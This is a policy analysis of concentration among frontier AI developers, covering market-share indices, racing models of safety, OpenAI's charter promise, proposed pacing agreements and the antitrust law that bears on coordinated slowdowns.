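FTC staff documented the rights that cloud companies obtained in exchange for money and compute, but some of those rights have since ended. Microsoft lost the last of its exclusivity over OpenAI in April 2026, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now buy compute from several suppliers.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds that suppliers shared by several laboratories have a less visible kind of influence. Scale AI prepared training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the same time, until Meta bought its stake in the company. Nvidia's choices about what its chips do well limit the model designs that its customers can realistically try. But the paper goes too far in calling Nvidia a sole supplier. Google's own TPUs provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimates, and much of Anthropic's compute comes from Amazon's Trainium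 chips.

Whether such influence amounts to control depends on the developer. Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI belong to parents that can replace their managers and cancel their projects, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent. The CMA examined Microsoft's influence over OpenAI when that influence was near its strongest and still found that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy. Anthropic's cloud investors have no votes, and Anthropic defied the Pentagon while three of its suppliers were selling cloud services to the military.

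So the claim is true of three of the five largest developers, because of ordinary ownership, and unproven for the other two. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, but none of them controls any of these five developers. That leaves about five groups making decisions at the frontier, which is still a small number for a technology that may matter so much.

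### How the count depends on what is one firm

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among 100 firms scores 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Suppose five developers have shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent. The index is:

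30² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 10² = 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250

If the largest developer controls the smallest, the two count as one firm with 40 per cent:

40² + 25² + 20² + 15² = 1,600 + 625 + 400 + 225 = 2,850

Nothing about the customers or the models has changed. The 600 extra points come from deciding that one developer makes the other's decisions.

Minority stakes fall between these two cases. In 2000 the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published a modified index that counts partial ownership. If the largest developer holds 15 per cent of the smallest without any votes, it has slightly less reason to take the smaller one's customers, and the index rises by:

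0.15 × 30 × 10 = 45

The result is 2,295, barely above the figure for two independent firms. But this adjustment captures only the stake's effect on competition for customers, and excludes any influence the larger developer has as a supplier of compute, which may matter more.

The invented shares are close to real ones. Epoch AI estimated that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The index for these five is about 2,220. Counting Google DeepMind and Anthropic as one firm, because Google holds shares in Anthropic and sells it compute, would raise it to about 3,220. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million.

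The choice of market matters as much. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, counted models instead of chips and found an index of only about 490 for developers in 2025. Its sample included 164 models from that year, many more than the five leaders produced. The index for cloud companies was 1,410. When the paper grouped developers by nationality, the index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, because nearly all the models came from the United States and China. People worried about military power may care more about the number of countries than the number of firms, which matters most to people worried about prices.

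### How long a lead lasts

Five companies can control frontier capability only if others cannot soon match it. The leading model changes often. Gemini 3 beat its rivals in late 2025, SemiAnalysis had written Google off by August 2026, and by November Google's new models were competing at the top again. These changes show real competition, but the lead has mostly passed among the same few companies. This competition benefits customers but does not help a government or university that wants its own frontier model.

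Open-weight models spread capability more widely. Epoch AI has estimated that the best of them trail the best closed models by about four months. They are also widely used on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, against 33 per cent for US developers. But OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market, because people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly don't go through it.

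How much a four-month delay matters depends on the task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes "meek" abilities, which smaller developers eventually match as chips and algorithms improve, from abilities that keep improving with more compute. A company that spends ten times as much as its rivals on a meek ability gets only a temporary lead. When further improvement remains valuable, owners of compute can entrench their advantage. Translating a contract is probably closer to a meek ability, because customers gain little once the translation is good enough. Finding a software flaw before the other side repairs it is closer to the other kind, and a four-month delay could decide the outcome.

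The same paper points out that if smaller developers do catch up, dangerous capabilities that only a few companies have today will reach many more. Open models therefore weaken the claim that a few companies control frontier AI, but they also make it harder to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them.

New companies can also reach the frontier. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it now rivals OpenAI. Departing researchers have since started many more companies, including Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop. These companies increase the number of people who can make their own decisions about research and safety. But new companies still depend on large ones for money and computing power. Nvidia has invested in Thinking Machines Lab, and Google is both a founding investor in Discovery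 Loop and its cloud supplier.

### The argument that fewer developers are safer

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) argues that this oligopoly is dangerous because it could give a handful of companies "unmitigated power over the rest of society". The opposing argument is that the danger comes from competition, because developers that fear losing a race will skip safety work, so fewer developers should mean a slower and more careful race.

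Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned this argument into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). It makes the following assumptions:

- There are *n* teams, and chance gives each one a capability between zero and a maximum, *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. If the team wins, *s* is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.
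- Precautions slow a team down, so its final score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins. At *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, they all choose the same level of safety:

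*s* = *μ* ÷ (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

The formula balances two effects. A small cut in precautions slightly raises a team's chance of winning, which matters more when enmity is high, but it also raises the risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. With more teams, each would have won less often, so each has less to lose by taking the risk.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1. If the leader were more careful than this, the second team would have an incentive to take more risk to overtake it.

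The table applies both rules with *μ* = 1, so a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would by going from the weakest possible team to the strongest.

| Enmity | What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No capabilities | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 1 | All capabilities | 67 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 0.5 | No capabilities | 0 | 60 per cent |
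| 0.5 | All capabilities | 42 per cent | 67 per cent |

Going from five teams to two reduces the danger in every row, and halving the enmity also reduces it. More surprisingly, the danger rises when teams know how close their rivals are. Public rankings of AI models give developers this information, so they may add to the competitive pressure.

The model supports mergers only in some cases. When capabilities are public, a merger that strengthens the leader widens its lead and lets it be more careful. But a merger between the leader's two nearest rivals could create a stronger challenger and have the opposite effect.

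The model's assumptions are also far from the present industry. In the model, the teams race once and only one wins, whereas several developers now release new AI systems every few months. The teams also cannot make agreements. Disaster is the only bad outcome, so a winner that uses its AI to dominate everyone else does no harm in the model unless the losers' enmity already reflects it.

The race model only partly fits events. As it predicts, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because a competitor might not pause. But OpenAI stopped training runs in 2026 while its rivals continued, which suggests that a public accident can make caution worthwhile even in a race.

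The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a newer model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two players each decide whether to race or pause. The outcome depends on the size of the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about the prize. Both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but distrust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. The danger of that last outcome ends if the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if it only has fewer chips. Merging American developers would not change how a Chinese developer judges the risk of catastrophe.

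### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter addressed this kind of race by promising that if a safety-conscious rival neared AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and assist it instead. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

In the racing model, keeping this promise would remove one team and strengthen the leader. It would also reduce OpenAI's enmity towards the leader to almost nothing, since helping a competitor win means accepting its victory as good enough.

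The difficulty is that OpenAI itself would have to decide that a rival was ahead, that the rival was careful and that AGI was near, just when its investors had most to lose from those conclusions. Developers tend to think they are more careful than their competitors, so each could sincerely make the same promise and never conclude that its conditions had been met. Microsoft could also have used its reported right to block a merger.

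Competition law adds another problem. OpenAI could legally stop a project on its own, but "assisting" would probably mean sharing researchers, models or compute, which requires an agreement between competitors or a merger. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that pooling resources, testing models jointly and sharing information could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust action may deter laboratories even when the benefits are clear.

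### Objections to having fewer developers

A company without serious rivals could raise prices, refuse customers or favour its own products, and customers would have nowhere else to go. A government that controlled or captured that company would have the same power. The Pentagon dispute shows why having several developers is useful, since Anthropic could refuse terms it thought unacceptable without denying the whole country access to AI. But this protection is limited, because OpenAI and Google signed agreements with the Pentagon, so Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from getting what it wanted.

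Reliance on one developer would also create a single point of failure. If every hospital, bank and ministry used the same model, one fault or successful attack could affect all of them at once, and no independently trained model would be ready to replace the one that failed. Developers already share some weak points, such as their dependence on TSMC for chips, but they train their models separately and don't make all the same mistakes.

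Outside scrutiny would also weaken. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, research groups without industrial amounts of compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. Rival laboratories are among the few organisations that can. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to find four incidents of its own. A sole developer would have no competitor's accidents to learn from and less reason to publish its own.

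Belfield proposed that the United States and its allies run frontier training jointly through a public-private partnership, which existing projects would gradually join. This would reduce the number of developers without leaving them in private hands. He thought the partnership could be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than projects run by technology giants or single states. The plan addresses concerns about corporate power better than concerns about a single point of failure, and the participating governments could still abuse the technology. Belfield acknowledged that his case depends on progress continuing to require enormous amounts of compute.

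### The proposal to slow down together

Developers might get the safety benefits of less competition without merging if they could agree to slow down. Amodei (2026) proposed this on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted each laboratory to give outside evaluators access, and companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are advanced enough for safety researchers to learn a lot from them.

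The agreement could take several forms. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the proposal, describes capability checkpoints. If a model could exploit software flaws above a certain rate, it would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer went further. Companies could also limit the compute in a training run, the design of the run or the use of AI to improve AI.

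Limits on AI's role in improving itself would be the hardest to check. The New Indian Express compares them with the treaties that capped nuclear missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Cloud companies' billing records could help tell the two apart, but they would not show how much of the research AI had done.

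### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", so companies cannot defend them by pointing to good effects.

A promise by rivals not to develop or release certain models looks much like a limit on output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, doubts that courts would accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The court called the association's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings "a frontal assault on the basic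 policy of the Sherman Act". AI may be different, because the potential harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who buy nothing from the developers. A company that relied on this argument would still risk years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from customers and state attorneys general, whatever the federal authorities decided.

The risk depends on how the developers organise a pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions of a scheme in which a developer tests its model for dangerous capabilities and stops work if the model fails. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone finds a way to reduce the danger.

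| Version | Legal risk in the United States | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Rivals can carry on |
| Developers agree to pause together | High; a court may find it illegal per se | Checks and penalties make the pause effective but also prove the agreement |
| Each developer makes a contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses | Lower, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product | The auditor must have access and authority |
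| The law requires tests and pauses | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | A legislature has to act |

European law poses similar problems. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, recalls that the EU fined carmakers over emissions technology. The European Commission found in 2021 that BMW, Volkswagen and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. It treated this limit on technical development as an infringement even though the companies had not fixed prices. The purpose differs, since the carmakers were holding back a protective technology and the AI developers would be holding back a risky one, but the Commission would still start by asking whether competitors agreed to restrict what they develop.

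Two laboratories that agree to slow down out of caution may break the Sherman Act, but if they merge, the combined company can slow down whenever its managers choose. Authorities could challenge the merger under the Clayton Act. If they allowed it, the companies would avoid the ban on such agreements, but they would permanently remove a competitor when they needed only a temporary pause.

### Waivers, guidance and suspicion

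Amodei acknowledged the legal problem and suggested in a footnote that governments could mediate between companies or waive antitrust restrictions. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Many people suspected the motives of the developers seeking an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reported. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* described resistance from lawmakers and smaller technology companies, who feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request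 a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that new rules would burden start-ups more than Anthropic, and questioned the independence of the evaluators. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, enough to give Accenture a reason to please Anthropic.

A company that leads the market gains if everyone slows down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares. An agreement that benefits the leader may still make the world safer, so the useful test is what it allows. Joint testing of models for dangerous abilities does not restrict competition on price and quality, whereas a cap on every developer's training compute protects whoever is ahead when it starts.

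Officials from both political camps thought existing law had room for safety work. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. He cited a 2014 statement by the two agencies that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. That precedent would fit warnings about a model's dangerous behaviour well, but it is much less help with agreements on release dates or the pace of development. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks laboratories need a government or private intermediary even to share safety research without legal risk.

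Clearer antitrust guidance on safety agreements has more support than an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of competition experts in November whether such agreements need special protection. Most rejected a formal exemption, and several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber represents business, but its panel was no more enthusiastic about an exemption than Ferguson was.

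The authorities were already rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead wants the new version to specify when courts should judge a pause under the rule of reason. This would help with the federal authorities, but judges and private plaintiffs would not have to follow it. A statute requiring developers to stop at defined levels of capability would give much firmer protection, though he considers it the least likely solution in the near term. Meanwhile, Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reported a new private lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow technological progress.
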